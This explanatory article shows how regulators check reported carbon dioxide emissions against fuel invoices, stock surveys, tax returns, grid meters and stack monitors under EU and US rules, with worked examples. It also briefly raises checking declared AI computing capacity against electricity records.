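# Checking reported emissions against fuel and energy records, and declared AI compute against electricity records

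## How fuel records yield an emissions figure

Governments that tax or cap carbon dioxide require power stations, steelworks and other large plants to report each year how much they released. In the European Union's Emissions Trading System, a plant's operator must surrender one allowance, a tradable permit, for each reported tonne, so an error in the report costs or saves the operator money. Most plants that burn coal or natural gas calculate their emissions from the fuel they used instead of measuring the carbon dioxide directly. The European Commission's *EU ETS Monitoring and Reporting* (2022), a short guide for operators, treats this as the most common case.

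Fuel is also recorded outside the plant. Suppliers invoice for it, tax offices charge duty on it and statisticians add it up. A regulator can compare the plant's report with one of these other records, which is called reconciliation. The difference that remains after the regulator has allowed for known causes is called the residual. Electricity is recorded in a similar way, so a regulator might be able to use utility records to test what a company declares about its AI computing capacity. Carbon dioxide comes first here because the comparison has a firm physical basis.

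### Why the fuel fixes the carbon dioxide

When coal burns in a boiler, nearly all of its carbon combines with oxygen to form carbon dioxide. A carbon atom has a mass of 12 units and a carbon dioxide molecule a mass of 44, so each tonne of carbon burned yields about 3.67 tonnes of the gas. The US Environmental Protection Agency's reference chapter *Bituminous And Subbituminous Coal Combustion* (1996) states that 99 percent of the carbon in coal becomes carbon dioxide, and that this share is relatively independent of how a boiler fires its coal. Most of the remaining carbon stays in the ash at the bottom of the furnace.

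Nitrogen oxide emissions, by contrast, cannot be calculated from a coal invoice alone, because they also depend on the plant's furnace, burners and exhaust treatment. Part of the nitrogen comes from the air, and it combines with oxygen at a rate that rises exponentially with flame temperature. The rest comes from the coal, but typically only 20 to 60 percent of that nitrogen turns into nitrogen oxides. By the EPA's figures, a tonne of coal burned on a moving grate can give off less than 4 kg of nitrogen oxides, while the same tonne in a furnace hot enough to melt the ash gives off 17 kg. A boiler burning powdered coal gives off about 7 kg per tonne if its burners sit in the corners, and about 11 kg for the same coal if they sit along the walls. New burners can then cut the total by a third or a half, and a catalyst in the exhaust can cut it by three quarters or more.

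Sulphur is an intermediate case. About 95 percent of the sulphur in bituminous coal leaves the boiler as gas, so emissions can be estimated fairly well from fuel records unless the operator installs a scrubber that removes nine tenths of it. Capturing carbon dioxide at the plant would make fuel records a less reliable guide to its emissions in the same way. Harnisch, Agyeman-Bonsu and colleagues (2006), in *Introduction*, a chapter in the guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), assume no capture by default and ask for any captured gas to be reported separately. Climate Leaders, an EPA programme for companies, pointed out that methane and nitrous oxide, the minor greenhouse gases from combustion, also need their own methods.

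### From deliveries to tonnes of carbon dioxide

The calculation has two steps. The first finds how much fuel the plant burned:

fuel burned = deliveries + opening stock − closing stock − fuel passed on

Stocks matter because coal can sit in a yard for months, so a plant may burn much more or less in a year than it buys. "Fuel passed on" covers anything the plant sold or sent to a neighbour. The EU rule, as reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 27 Determination of activity data*, lets an operator either use this sum or meter the fuel continuously at the process that burns it. National fuel accounts use the same calculation, with production and imports in place of deliveries.

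The second step turns fuel into gas:

emissions = fuel burned × heating value × emission factor × share oxidised

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) defines each term. The heating value is the energy that a tonne of fuel releases when it burns completely, less the heat used to evaporate the water formed. The emission factor is the carbon dioxide released per unit of that energy, assuming all the carbon burns. The share oxidised corrects for carbon that did not burn. An analyst who applies it to an emission factor already reduced for unburned carbon makes the deduction twice. The GHG Institute, a training body, notes that some tables give a gross heating value, which is slightly larger because it includes the heat held in the water vapour. The heating value and emission factor have to use the same convention.

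Emissions are calculated from the energy in coal rather than its weight because a tonne of coal also contains water and ash, in amounts that vary from one coal to another. *Annex VI* (2012), in the Official Journal of the European Union, gives default values that it credits to the IPCC's 2006 guidelines. Ordinary bituminous coal has a heating value of 25.8 GJ per tonne and an emission factor of 94.6 kg of carbon dioxide per GJ. For lignite, a wet brown coal, the values are 11.9 GJ per tonne and 101.0 kg per GJ. A tonne of lignite therefore emits about half as much as a tonne of bituminous coal (1.20 tonnes against 2.44), but per unit of energy the two differ by only 7 percent. Someone who knows the energy in a shipment can estimate its emissions fairly closely without knowing exactly what type of coal it contains.

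Take a power station that receives 1,000,000 tonnes of bituminous coal in a year. Its stockpile falls from 200,000 to 150,000 tonnes, and it passes no coal on. With the default values, and with all the carbon oxidised, the sum runs:

- Fuel burned: 1,000,000 + 200,000 − 150,000 = 1,050,000 tonnes
- Energy: 1,050,000 × 25.8 = 27.09 million GJ
- Emissions: 27.09 million × 94.6 kg = 2.56 million tonnes of carbon dioxide

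Suppose the operator reports 2.30 million tonnes. That is 0.26 million tonnes, or about 10 percent, below the expected figure. If 1 percent of the carbon stayed in the ash, the expected figure would drop to 2.54 million and the shortfall to 9 percent, so unburned carbon explains very little. Stocks matter more, because an inspector who looked only at deliveries would expect 2.44 million tonnes and find a gap of 6 percent, little more than half the true one.

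The gap is equivalent to about 108,000 tonnes of coal. Missing coal is only one possible cause. The operator's figure would be exactly right if the coal had a heating value of 23.2 GJ per tonne instead of 25.8. This is plausible because, according to the EPA chapter, carbon content varies within each class of coal depending on the mine. The defaults are averages, so they can show the inspector that the gap needs explaining but can't identify the cause. The next step is to request a laboratory analysis of the coal the plant received.

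### Plants whose products contain carbon

A power station sells electricity, which contains no carbon. A steelworks or a chemical plant ships some of its carbon out through the gate, and in guidance of January 2025 the European Commission explains that a simple correction for unburned fuel cannot cope with this. The operator draws up a full mass balance instead, an account in which the carbon that enters must equal the carbon that leaves plus the change in what the site holds:

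emissions = 3.664 × (carbon in inputs − carbon in products − carbon passed on − increase in carbon stocks)

The factor 3.664 is the EU's value for converting carbon to carbon dioxide. Each carbon term is a mass multiplied by a carbon content. *Metal Industry Emissions* (Dawidowski, Kolmogortseva and colleagues, 2019), another IPCC chapter, lists default carbon contents for the steel industry: 0.83 for coke, 0.806 for coal injected into the blast furnace, 0.121 for limestone, 0.17 for blast furnace gas and 0.01 for steel. It also lists 0.671 for steam coal. Using that value for the power station above gives 2.58 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, within 1 percent of the energy-based figure.

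Suppose a steelworks uses 400,000 tonnes of coke, 150,000 tonnes of injected coal and 100,000 tonnes of limestone to make a million tonnes of steel, with no change in stocks. These inputs contain about 465,000 tonnes of carbon. The steel contains 10,000 tonnes. The works also pipes 500,000 tonnes of blast furnace gas, a weak fuel that the furnace gives off, to a power station next door, and this gas contains 85,000 tonnes of carbon. That leaves 370,000 tonnes of carbon, or 1.36 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

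The deduction for carbon in the steel hardly changes the result, but without the deduction for the gas the works would have to report 1.67 million tonnes. The carbon in the gas is still emitted elsewhere, and under the rule that Harnisch and colleagues set out for national inventories, a neighbour that burns the gas takes on the emissions. Every deduction gives an operator a way to report less, and a deduction for fuel passed on is credible only if the recipient's account shows the same quantity coming in. The Commission does not allow a few deductions. For example, carbon dioxide chemically bound in soda ash or urea counts as emitted even though it leaves the site in a product. An operator may also treat very small amounts of carbon in slag or waste as zero, which simplifies the paperwork and slightly raises the reported figure.

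### Who keeps the records, and what each gains

No single body holds all the quantities in these formulas. The table lists the main bodies that hold them and the direction in which money or convenience might bias each one's figures. These incentives are inferred from who pays whom, and the table does not show how often anyone acts on them.

| Keeper | Record | Gain from a high figure | Gain from a low figure |
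|---|---|---|---|
| Plant operator | Meter readings, stock surveys, emissions report | More free allowances, where a scheme bases them on past emissions | Fewer allowances to buy |
| Fuel supplier | Invoices, weighbridge tickets | More revenue from the customer | Less tax or royalty on hidden sales |
| Tax office | Duty returns | More revenue | None for the office, but the companies that file the returns pay less |
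| Statistics office | Survey returns, energy balances | None directly, though officials above it may want to show growth | None directly, though officials above it may have an energy target to meet |
| Grid company | Electricity meter readings | More income from a plant that buys power | Smaller payments to a plant that sells power |

A supplier's invoice is useful because the seller wants it to show more tonnes and the buyer wants fewer, so both have reason to check the scales. Governments often have an interest in accurate measurement too, and the EU regulation refers to legal control of measuring instruments for purposes including taxation and fair trading. Tax records are good where duty applies, because the law fixes when duty on a fuel falls due. Fuel that is exempt from duty may have far less detailed records, or none.

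A grid company's electricity records can help check a power station's reported emissions, even though the company has no data on coal. If the plant in the example turns 38 percent of the coal's heat into electricity, its 27.09 million GJ become about 2.86 million megawatt-hours, which the grid meter records. A report of 2.30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would imply that the plant burned less coal for the same output, at an efficiency of just over 42 percent. Some modern plants reach that level, but the operator of an older plant that achieved 38 percent the year before would have to explain the increase. A data centre draws electricity from the grid instead of supplying it, and its meter readings may indicate what computing equipment is inside.

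### When a record counts as independent evidence

An operator may use invoices to calculate the emissions it reports, and the Commission's guidance lists them among the data that a plant's monitoring plan can draw on. A regulator may also use invoices to check the report, but it cannot check a figure against the same invoice that the operator used to calculate it.

Suppose the operator of the coal plant calculates emissions from invoices but leaves out those covering 108,000 tonnes of coal. The formula then gives 2.30 million tonnes of emissions, and an auditor who repeats the calculation from the same file gets the same result. Repeating the calculation can reveal an arithmetic error or a mistyped quantity, but not the missing coal. The supplier's ledger could reveal it, since it still shows a million tonnes sold. A belt scale at the boiler could reveal a clerk's mistake in the invoice file,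 but it would be less useful if the omission were deliberate, because the operator owns the scale and keeps its readings.

A record is independent evidence only if the reporter did not make it and cannot alter it. In the EU, an accredited verifier examines each report before it goes to the regulator, but the operator hires the verifier and supplies the information. The verifier is therefore judging the operator's own records, and adds no second measurement unless it gets one from someone else. Official statistics are not independent either if the statistics office got its coal figure by sending the operator a questionnaire. An invoice may not be independent if the supplier and the plant have the same parent company, because the supplier may be willing to change it on request.

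Independence in this sense protects against a reporter who alters the figures. It gives less protection against shared error, because comparing two records can't reveal an error that is in both. If the supplier's weighbridge reads 3 percent low, the invoice, the supplier's ledger and a report calculated from the invoice will all be 3 percent low, though nobody is at fault. The operator and the inspector also share an error if they both use the default 25.8 GJ per tonne for a coal that actually holds 27. To rule out shared errors, an inspector needs the quantity measured on another instrument and the heating value measured from a separate sample of the coal.

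## Checking a facility report against invoices, meters and stocks

An EU plant's annual emissions report follows a monitoring plan, which the operator writes in advance and the national regulator approves. The plan sets out which fuels the site burns, which instruments weigh or meter them, and how staff convert the readings into tonnes of carbon dioxide. The operator must also keep records that let the verifier and the regulator repeat the calculation.

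Under the European Commission's monitoring regulation, the operator sends two documents with the plan. One shows that the operator will measure each significant fuel accurately enough. The other is a risk assessment of where errors could enter the figures and what the operator does to catch them. After approval, the operator needs permission to add a fuel, change the accuracy level or switch from fuel calculations to stack instruments. If it is unsure whether a change needs permission, it must run the old and new methods side by side and keep both results. Without such rules, an operator could calculate its emissions in several ways and report the lowest result.

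The operator may use a cautious estimate for minor fuels, meaning those that together emit less than 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or less than 2 percent of the site's total up to a cap of 20,000 tonnes, whichever is greater. The coal-fired power station in the earlier example emits 2.56 million tonnes, and 2 percent of that would be 51,000 tonnes, so the cap applies. Emissions from the emergency generators' diesel would be well below it.

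### How accurate the fuel figure must be

An operator can meter its fuel continuously, which suits natural gas, or add up deliveries and stock changes, which suits coal. Either way, the figure has to meet an accuracy requirement called a tier. Annex II of the regulation sets four tiers for the quantity of fuel burned, each with a maximum uncertainty over the whole year. A limit of 1.5 percent means that the true quantity should lie within 1.5 percent of the reported one 95 times out of 100, allowing for bias as well as random error. The table applies the limits to the power station's 1,050,000 tonnes of coal.

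| Tier | Maximum uncertainty | In tonnes of coal | In tonnes of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.5% | 78,750 | 192,000 |
| 2 | ±5.0% | 52,500 | 128,000 |
| 3 | ±2.5% | 26,250 | 64,000 |
| 4 | ±1.5% | 15,750 | 38,000 |

A plant that emits more than 50,000 tonnes a year must normally meet the highest tier for its main fuels. The operator can ask for a lower tier if the highest is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive. Under the regulation, a cost is unreasonable if it exceeds the benefit, which the regulator calculates by multiplying the gain in accuracy by the fuel's average annual emissions and a reference price of €80 per tonne. If the power station's scales are accurate only to 2.5 percent, and better scales would improve this by one percentage point, the gain is 25,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide, worth €2.05 million a year. The operator has to buy the better scales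 if they cost less than that. For a plant emitting 60,000 tonnes, the same improvement is worth only €48,000 a year, so its regulator may have to accept less accurate scales.

Stockpiles are harder to measure than deliveries. A surveyor estimates the volume of a coal heap and multiplies it by a density that varies with how tightly the coal is packed. The regulation requires the operator to include this uncertainty if the site can store at least 5 percent of a year's fuel. The power station held 200,000 tonnes at the start of the year, about 19 percent of what it burned, so the rule applies.

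If the delivery scales are accurate to 0.5 percent over the year and each stock survey to 5 percent, the possible errors are 5,000 tonnes for deliveries, 10,000 for the opening stock and 7,500 for the closing stock. If these errors are independent, the analyst takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a combined error of about 13,500 tonnes, or 1.3 percent of the coal burned. The plant therefore meets tier 4. If the surveys were accurate only to 7 percent, the combined error would be 1.7 percent and the plant would fail tier 4 despite its accurate delivery scales.

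An operator that can't measure its stocks directly at reasonable cost may estimate them from earlier years' data or take them from its audited accounts. As a last resort, a plant that can't meet even tier 1 for a fuel may use another method if the uncertainty for the whole site stays within a set limit. The limit is 7.5 percent for the smallest plants, 5 percent for medium ones and 2.5 percent for those emitting more than 500,000 tonnes.

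### When an invoice can replace the plant's own scales

An operator that relies on its own instruments must assess their uncertainty and compare it with the tier limit at least once a year and after every calibration. If an instrument's uncertainty exceeds the limit, the operator must correct the instrument and notify the regulator.

The regulation requires the operator to use a measurement system outside its control, such as a supplier's meter, when that system meets at least as high a tier, gives more reliable results and is less prone to undetected errors. The operator can read the supplier's meter directly or take the quantities from invoices. It may use invoices only if the buyer and seller are independent of each other, which rules out bills from a sister company. Where the law controls the accuracy of scales used in trade, the operator can use the legal error limit as the uncertainty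 without further evidence. If that limit is looser than the tier allows, the operator must get proof of accuracy from the supplier.

These conditions favour the most accurate record, but an invoice that goes into the report is no longer available to check it.

The regulation also limits the choice of heating values and carbon contents. Laboratories normally need accreditation, and the operator must agree a sampling plan with the regulator. The operator must then use every analysis made of a given property, so it cannot test a cargo five times and keep the lowest result. A supplier's guaranteed value is acceptable only if the fuel's carbon content is consistent to within 1 percent, a limit that refined fuels can meet far more easily than coal.

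### What the verifier and the regulator look for

The EU's verification regulation (2018/2067) requires the verifier to trace reported figures back to their original source, compare them with outside data and redo calculations. At the power station, the verifier could take a sample of coal cargoes and follow each from the weighbridge ticket to the invoice, the payment and the emissions spreadsheet.

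A supplier in the United States may invoice a cargo of coal as 60,000 short tons, each equal to 0.907 tonnes. A clerk who enters this as 60,000 tonnes overstates the cargo by about 5,600 tonnes. The verifier can find the mistake by comparing the invoice with the weight recorded on arrival. Coal traders also often issue a provisional invoice when a ship loads and a final one after it unloads. If the clerk enters both, the plant counts the cargo twice, but the verifier can match the two invoices by the ship's name and date. An omitted cargo has no line in the spreadsheet, so the verifier has to start from the payments ledger or a supplier's statement and check that each cargo appears in the report.

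Errors from measuring stocks on the wrong date are harder to notice because every document can be genuine. Suppose that surveyors measure the coal heap on 20 December, the operator uses the result as its year-end stock, and no coal arrives in the last eleven days of the year. The plant burns about 2,900 tonnes a day, so the heap holds nearly 32,000 tonnes more on 20 December than on 31 December. The formula treats that coal as unburned, so reported emissions are about 77,000 tonnes, or 3 percent, too low.

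If the operator opens the following year's account with the same 20 December figure, it will report the missing emissions a year late, but if it opens with the true figure for 31 December, the coal will never enter the accounts. A verifier can catch this omission by checking that each year's opening stock equals the previous year's closing stock. The regulation lets an operator divide its years on another convenient day where a full calendar year is impracticable, but the operator must adjust the quantities to the calendar year and treat the difference consistently in the next one.

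The verification regulation sets the threshold for a significant error at 2 percent of reported emissions for plants that emit more than 500,000 tonnes and 5 percent for smaller ones. For the power station, 2 percent is about 51,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The stock-date error exceeds that, but the short-ton error, at about 14,000 tonnes, does not. The operator still has to correct any error the verifier finds, even one below the threshold. The threshold determines how thoroughly the verifier must check the report and whether it can approve a report with uncorrected errors.

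The regulator receives the verified report and can question it, inspect the site or reject it. If an operator submits no acceptable report, the regulator makes its own cautious estimate of the emissions, and the operator must surrender allowances for that amount. This removes most of the benefit of keeping poor records. It does little to prevent an operator from leaving a fuel delivery out of an otherwise convincing report, because the regulator has no reason to replace that report with its own estimate.

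### Fuel records in the American programme

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program collects similar information but is not tied to an emissions market. It covers about 8,200 facilities, fuel suppliers and carbon dioxide injection sites, according to a rule in the Federal Register (2026), and most of the facilities emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year. A US power station does not have to buy an allowance for each tonne it reports to the programme, so it saves less by under-reporting than a European one would.

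American tiers are methods of calculation, and unlike the European tiers they do not each correspond to a percentage of permitted uncertainty. The federal rule has four for burning fuel:

| Tier | Source of the fuel quantity | How the operator gets to carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company records | Default heating value and emission factor |
| 2 | Company records | Measured heating value, default emission factor |
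| 3 | Company records for solid fuels, meters or tank readings for liquids, meters for gases | Measured carbon content |
| 4 | Not needed | Instruments in the stack |

Small boilers can use tier 1 or 2. Larger units generally need tier 3 or 4, but those burning natural gas or distillate oil can use tier 2 because the composition of these fuels varies little.

"Company records" include scale and tank readings, suppliers' bills, and fuel use that the operator has calculated from steam output or hours of operation. The federal rule exempts a supplier's billing meter from the programme's calibration requirements if the supplier and the plant have no common owner. The European rule on invoices sets a similar condition.

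In the US programme, each reporter certifies its own figures and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks them, with no equivalent of the European verifier. EPA's *Q42. How are emissions data verified?* defends this arrangement as better suited to a federal programme of this type than third-party verification. Software starts checking the data as the reporter enters it. EPA's *Subpart Validation Report* explains that the software checks for missing data and for values outside an expected range. It marks the most serious problems with a stop sign, and the reporter must fix these or ask EPA's help desk for an exception before submitting.

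The second round of checks comes after certification. EPA (2015) describes thousands of checks across the two rounds, some for every report and others written for a particular industry. According to EPA, the checks test whether a report is consistent with itself and with expected ranges for similar plants, and they include statistical analysis. Staff review the flags by hand (EPA, *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Report Verification*, 2017). The reporter must then explain why the flagged figure is right or correct it and resubmit.

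EPA (2015) compared the system with other ways of verifying reports and cited the thousands of potential errors it had flagged and the numerous reports that had been corrected. It concluded that certification by the reporters alone would be much weaker. It also rejected a system based only on inspections, because even 100 site visits a year would reach just 1.25 percent of reporters. The count of potential errors does not show how many were real mistakes, or how many tonnes the corrections added or removed.

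Range checks work well against large unit errors. A plant that enters its gas use in cubic feet where the form expects thousands of cubic feet will report a thousand times too much, far more than any similar plant. Range checks are much weaker against the short-ton error or a missing cargo, since a mild winter or a long repair can easily cause a 5 or 10 percent change. Comparison with the previous year is also difficult because EPA lets reporters change their calculation method between years, and even within a year, as long as they meet the conditions for the new one.

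The checks also miss any error in the prescribed calculation method. An oil and gas company, for example, could have followed an earlier rule for calculating methane exactly, passed every check and still reported less than it released. Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, reports that one industry consultant expected the revised rule to raise some companies' reported methane four- to tenfold, while another put the increase at roughly 16 percent. These industry forecasts differ widely, but the gas producer EQT did name the new rule as one reason its reported methane rose in 2025.

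EPA can check a facility's report against one outside record, because fuel suppliers also report to the programme. A gas distributor has to list large customers by meter if they receive enough gas to emit roughly 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide when burned. EPA can compare the volume delivered with what the customer says it burned. This is harder for coal and oil, which may pass through several traders and storage sites before anyone burns them.

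### The American programme in December 2026

On 16 September 2025, EPA proposed ending emissions reporting for 46 source categories, starting with 2025 emissions. The proposal would also end reporting by local gas distribution companies and suspend reporting by the rest of the oil and gas industry until the 2034 reporting year. The 46 categories include suppliers, so EPA would lose figures from fuel sellers as well as from the plants that buy their fuel.

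EPA has postponed the 2025 reports twice while it considers the proposal. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline from 31 March to 30 October 2026. E&E News's *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* reported at the time that the agency expected to finalise the repeal by October. EPA had not finalised it by 8 October, when it issued an interim rule that moved the deadline again, to 10 March 2027. The notice from EPA (2026) gives the public 45 days to comment and leaves open further changes to the 2025 reports.

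By early December EPA had announced no final decision on the repeal. The reporting duty therefore remains in force, but nobody has yet had to file a report for 2025. *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data*, by the research group Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, gives 2023 as the last year with public data. Some states have meanwhile expanded their own requirements, according to *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, which warns companies that they may need to stay ready for both systems. Santarsiero found that many oil and gas companies asked EPA to keep the federal programme, though the industry also lobbied to loosen its methane rules.

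Delay makes checking harder even if the programme survives. An engineer asked in April 2027 about a coal heap may have to explain a survey from January 2025. The invoices will still exist, but no one can measure the heap again because it will be gone.

### Fuel suppliers and tax records

The EU's second emissions trading system, ETS2, covers fuel for road transport, buildings and smaller industry. It regulates the companies that supply the fuel, because checking every driver and household would be impossible. Each supplier reports how much fuel it has released for consumption. Under the monitoring regulation, fuel counts as released when excise duty falls due, unless a country has chosen a different point.

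Duty returns give the regulator a second document about the same fuel. If a supplier's returns show 100 million litres of diesel and its emissions report starts from 90 million, the regulator can ask about the other 10 million, which would emit about 27,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The comparison will expose a missing depot or a faulty conversion from litres to tonnes. It will miss a faulty depot meter if the supplier used its readings for both documents, and it will miss fuel smuggled past the tax office, because the supplier will leave that out of the emissions report too. For heavily taxed fuels, the tax office's own inspections also help.

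A supplier can report the right total and still misstate who burned the fuel. It multiplies its sales by a "scope factor", the share that goes to the sectors ETS2 covers. Farming is normally outside the system, so a supplier that sells a tenth of its diesel to farmers has a scope factor of 0.9 and needs no allowances for that tenth. The supplier therefore gains by overstating sales to farmers. A farmer may also resell the diesel to someone who uses it on the road. If farm diesel carries a lower tax rate, the supplier has to declare it separately on its duty return, which can help in checking the sales it claims to have made to farmers. The return does not show who uses the fuel after the sale.

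A power station or factory in the original trading system already surrenders allowances for its fuel, so charging its supplier as well would count the same carbon twice. The European Commission's *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation* (2025) explains that, to avoid this, these plants must now report their fuel suppliers and the quantities they bought. The supplier owes nothing under ETS2 for fuel it sells to such a plant, so it has an incentive to overstate the sale, while the plant has an incentive to understate it. The regulator can therefore check each report against the other.

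### Ships

When a ship takes on fuel, the supplier provides a bunker delivery note with the fuel's quantity and density. The EU's shipping rules let a company calculate fuel use from these notes and periodic tank readings. The company can also use tank readings alone, fit flow meters at the engines, or measure carbon dioxide in the exhaust.

The first method uses the same calculation as for the coal yard. A ship that starts a period with 800 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, takes on 1,500 and ends with 600 has burned 1,700 tonnes. At the standard factor of 3.114 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of fuel, it has emitted about 5,300 tonnes.

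To find the mass of fuel in a tank, the crew measures the depth of the oil, uses a table to convert depth to volume and multiplies by density. They have to correct for the tilt of the ship and the temperature of the oil. Heavy fuel oil is kept warm so that it will flow, and it expands as it heats. Someone who combines a volume measured at 50°C with a density stated for 15°C will overstate the mass by 2 or 3 percent. Much of the error cancels if the crew makes the same mistake in the opening and closing readings, but not if a new engineer corrects it halfway through the year.

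A supplier can make a delivery note wrong by blowing air into the oil, which raises its level in the tank. The ship then pays for fuel it has not received, and a report based on the note will overstate its emissions. Another reading after the bubbles have escaped can reveal the shortfall. Singapore, the world's largest bunkering port, made mass flow meters compulsory for deliveries of marine fuel oil in 2017 to deal with disputes over quantity. If a fuel purchase has no delivery note, the report will understate emissions. Tank readings can reveal the missing note, since the level rises with no delivery on record, but the ship's crew takes the readings, so they are not an independent check.

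### Errors that get through

The table compares three kinds of check on how much fuel a plant burned. The entries are inferences from how the checks work, not measured detection rates.

| Error | EPA's electronic checks | EU verifier with the plant's records | A seller's or tax office's own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units wrong by a factor of 1,000 | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely |
| Short tons entered as tonnes | Unlikely | Likely if the sample includes the cargo | Likely |
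| Delivery omitted by mistake | Only if large | Likely, from the payments ledger | Likely |
| Cargo counted twice | Only if large | Likely | Likely |
| Stock measured on the wrong date | Unlikely | Likely | No |
| Purchase kept off the plant's books | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only if the seller recorded it |
| False claim that the plant resold fuel | Unlikely | Only if the verifier contacts the supposed buyer | Only from the supposed buyer |
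| Buyer and seller falsify an invoice together | Unlikely | Unlikely | Not from the seller |

A plant could deduct fuel that it burned by inventing a resale, and the false invoice would look like a real one. The verifier therefore needs confirmation from the supposed buyer, ideally with a weighbridge ticket from the buyer's site.

A buyer and seller can agree to understate the tonnage on an invoice and still have it match the bank records. Suppose the power station buys a million tonnes of coal at €100 a tonne and the seller agrees to invoice 892,000 tonnes at €112. The payment is still about €100 million. The 108,000 tonnes missing from the invoice would have produced about 264,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so at €80 per allowance the plant saves €21 million. That is a fifth of its coal bill, enough to share with the seller. A verifier who checks only that invoices match payments would miss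 the fraud. A price 12 percent above the market might raise suspicion, although coal prices differ with quality and contract date. The railway or port that carried the coal would have better evidence, because it charges by weight and gains nothing from the fraud.

Even independent measurements that a company pays for can be falsified. Over about a decade, employees of Shell's refinery on Pulau Bukom, an island off Singapore, loaded stolen gas oil onto tankers and bribed surveyors who were supposed to measure what the ships took on. The surveyors could sign false figures for a loading, but the oil was still missing from the refinery's tanks. Shell noticed unexplained losses and went to the police in 2017, and in 2022 a court sentenced one of the ringleaders to 29 years in prison.

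## Comparing fuel records with continuous stack monitors

A power station can also measure carbon dioxide as it leaves the smokestack, using a continuous emission monitoring system (CEMS). The system does not rely on invoices, weighbridges or stock surveys, so a supplier's scale that reads 3 percent low does not affect its measurements. An operator that kept a coal delivery off its books would also have to tamper with the CEMS to make the two records agree.

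Most fossil-fuelled power stations in the United States must run stack monitors or an equivalent and send their hourly emissions to EPA every quarter (EPA, 2021). The agency has collected these figures since 1995, according to EPA's *CAMD’s Power Sector Emissions Data User Guide* (2020). The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency of the US Department of Energy, separately asks plants how much fuel they burned. Anyone can therefore compare a stack figure with a fuel figure for the same plant and year. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act require the monitoring, so EPA's proposal to cut back its greenhouse gas reporting programme would not by itself end that requirement.

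### From stack gas to tonnes

A stack monitor's software computes emissions from the share of carbon dioxide in the gas and the amount of gas flowing past:

emissions = concentration × flow × density of carbon dioxide × time

Take the coal-fired power station from the earlier examples. Its stack gas might be 12 percent carbon dioxide by volume and flow at 1.24 million cubic metres an hour, expressed at 0°C and normal air pressure. A cubic metre of pure carbon dioxide then weighs 1.964 kg, so the sum runs:

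- Each hour: 1,240,000 × 0.12 × 1.964 kg = 292 tonnes
- Each year: 292 × 8,760 hours = 2.56 million tonnes

The flow monitor measures the speed of the gas. The software multiplies this speed by the cross-sectional area of the stack and corrects for temperature and pressure. At 130°C the gas takes up nearly 50 percent more space than at 0°C, and it would rise at about 20 metres per second in a stack 5.7 metres wide. If the thermometer read 10 degrees too low, the calculated emissions would be 2.5 percent too high.

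Water vapour can cause a larger error. Some analysers dry the gas before measuring it, which raises the share of carbon dioxide in what remains. If 8 percent of the stack gas is water and the software multiplies the dry concentration by the wet flow, the calculated emissions are almost 9 percent too high.

Monitors also break down, and the operator then has to fill the gap with substitute data. EPA found that substitute data make up a fraction of a percent of all the emissions data, so gaps matter little. A flow monitor that runs all year but reads 5 percent high would leave no gap, yet add 128,000 tonnes to the power station's reported emissions.

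### Why flow is harder to check than concentration

*Carbon dioxide emission tallies for 210 U.S. coal-fired power plants* (Jeffrey Quick, Utah Geological Survey, 2013) describes the rules for checking the concentration analyser. Operators test it every day against bottled gas with a known carbon dioxide content, and its reading must be within one percentage point of the bottle's value. Stack gas is typically 8 to 14 percent carbon dioxide, so this allows a relative error of roughly 7 to 12 percent.

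Much of that error cancels over a year because the monitors are calibrated anew each day. For the plant with the fewest readings in his sample, about 3,500 hours or 145 days, Quick assumed a daily error of 10 percent. Dividing that by the square root of 145 gives an error of 0.8 percent over the whole period. A leak that lets air into the sampling line would lower every reading, but the audits that each plant must hold once or twice a year easily detect leaks.

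Technicians can't calibrate the flow monitor in the same way, because that would take an enormous known volume of flue gas. Instead, they put a probe into the stack, measure the gas speed by one of EPA's approved methods, and compare the result with the monitor's. According to UARG (2014), a power-industry group, a monitoring system within 7.5 percent of the manual measurement needs only one test a year, and one that differs by 7.5 to 10 percent needs two. A monitor can therefore pass with a reading 5 percent away from the manual measurement, which may itself be wrong.

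EPA's original flow test, Method 2, had a known tendency to overstate the flow. Gas moves more slowly near the wall of a stack than in the middle, and it may swirl or rise at an angle, but Method 2 did not account for this. According to Quick, the problem was noticed because some plants reported implausibly high sulphur dioxide emissions, which are calculated from the same flow figure. EPA then modified the method and approved others. Since the flow figure also determines how many sulphur dioxide permits a plant needs, an operator with a choice of tests has a reason to prefer one that gives a low result.

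Swirl can also cause errors in the permanent monitor. Many stacks have an ultrasonic monitor, which times pulses of sound that travel diagonally across the gas. If the sound path slopes at 45 degrees and the gas moves sideways along it at a tenth of its upward speed, the monitor reads 10 percent too high or too low, depending on the direction of the swirl. A second path that crosses the first has the opposite error, so the average of the two is close to the true speed.

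The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a scale-model smokestack to study such errors. Its engineers send a known flow of air through the model, distort it as bends and ducts would in a real stack, and compare each instrument's reading with the known value. They found that measurements along a single ultrasonic path could be badly wrong in swirling flow, and that using two crossing paths was much more accurate. These experiments do not measure the error at any particular power station, because nobody knows the true flow there.

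### The European rule on corroboration

The European Commission's monitoring regulation sets four tiers of maximum uncertainty for a year's carbon dioxide emissions measured by stack monitors: 10, 7.5, 5 and 2.5 percent. Even the strictest of these allows more uncertainty than the top tier for the quantity of fuel burned, which allows 1.5 percent, though calculating emissions from fuel adds errors from the heating value and the emission factor.

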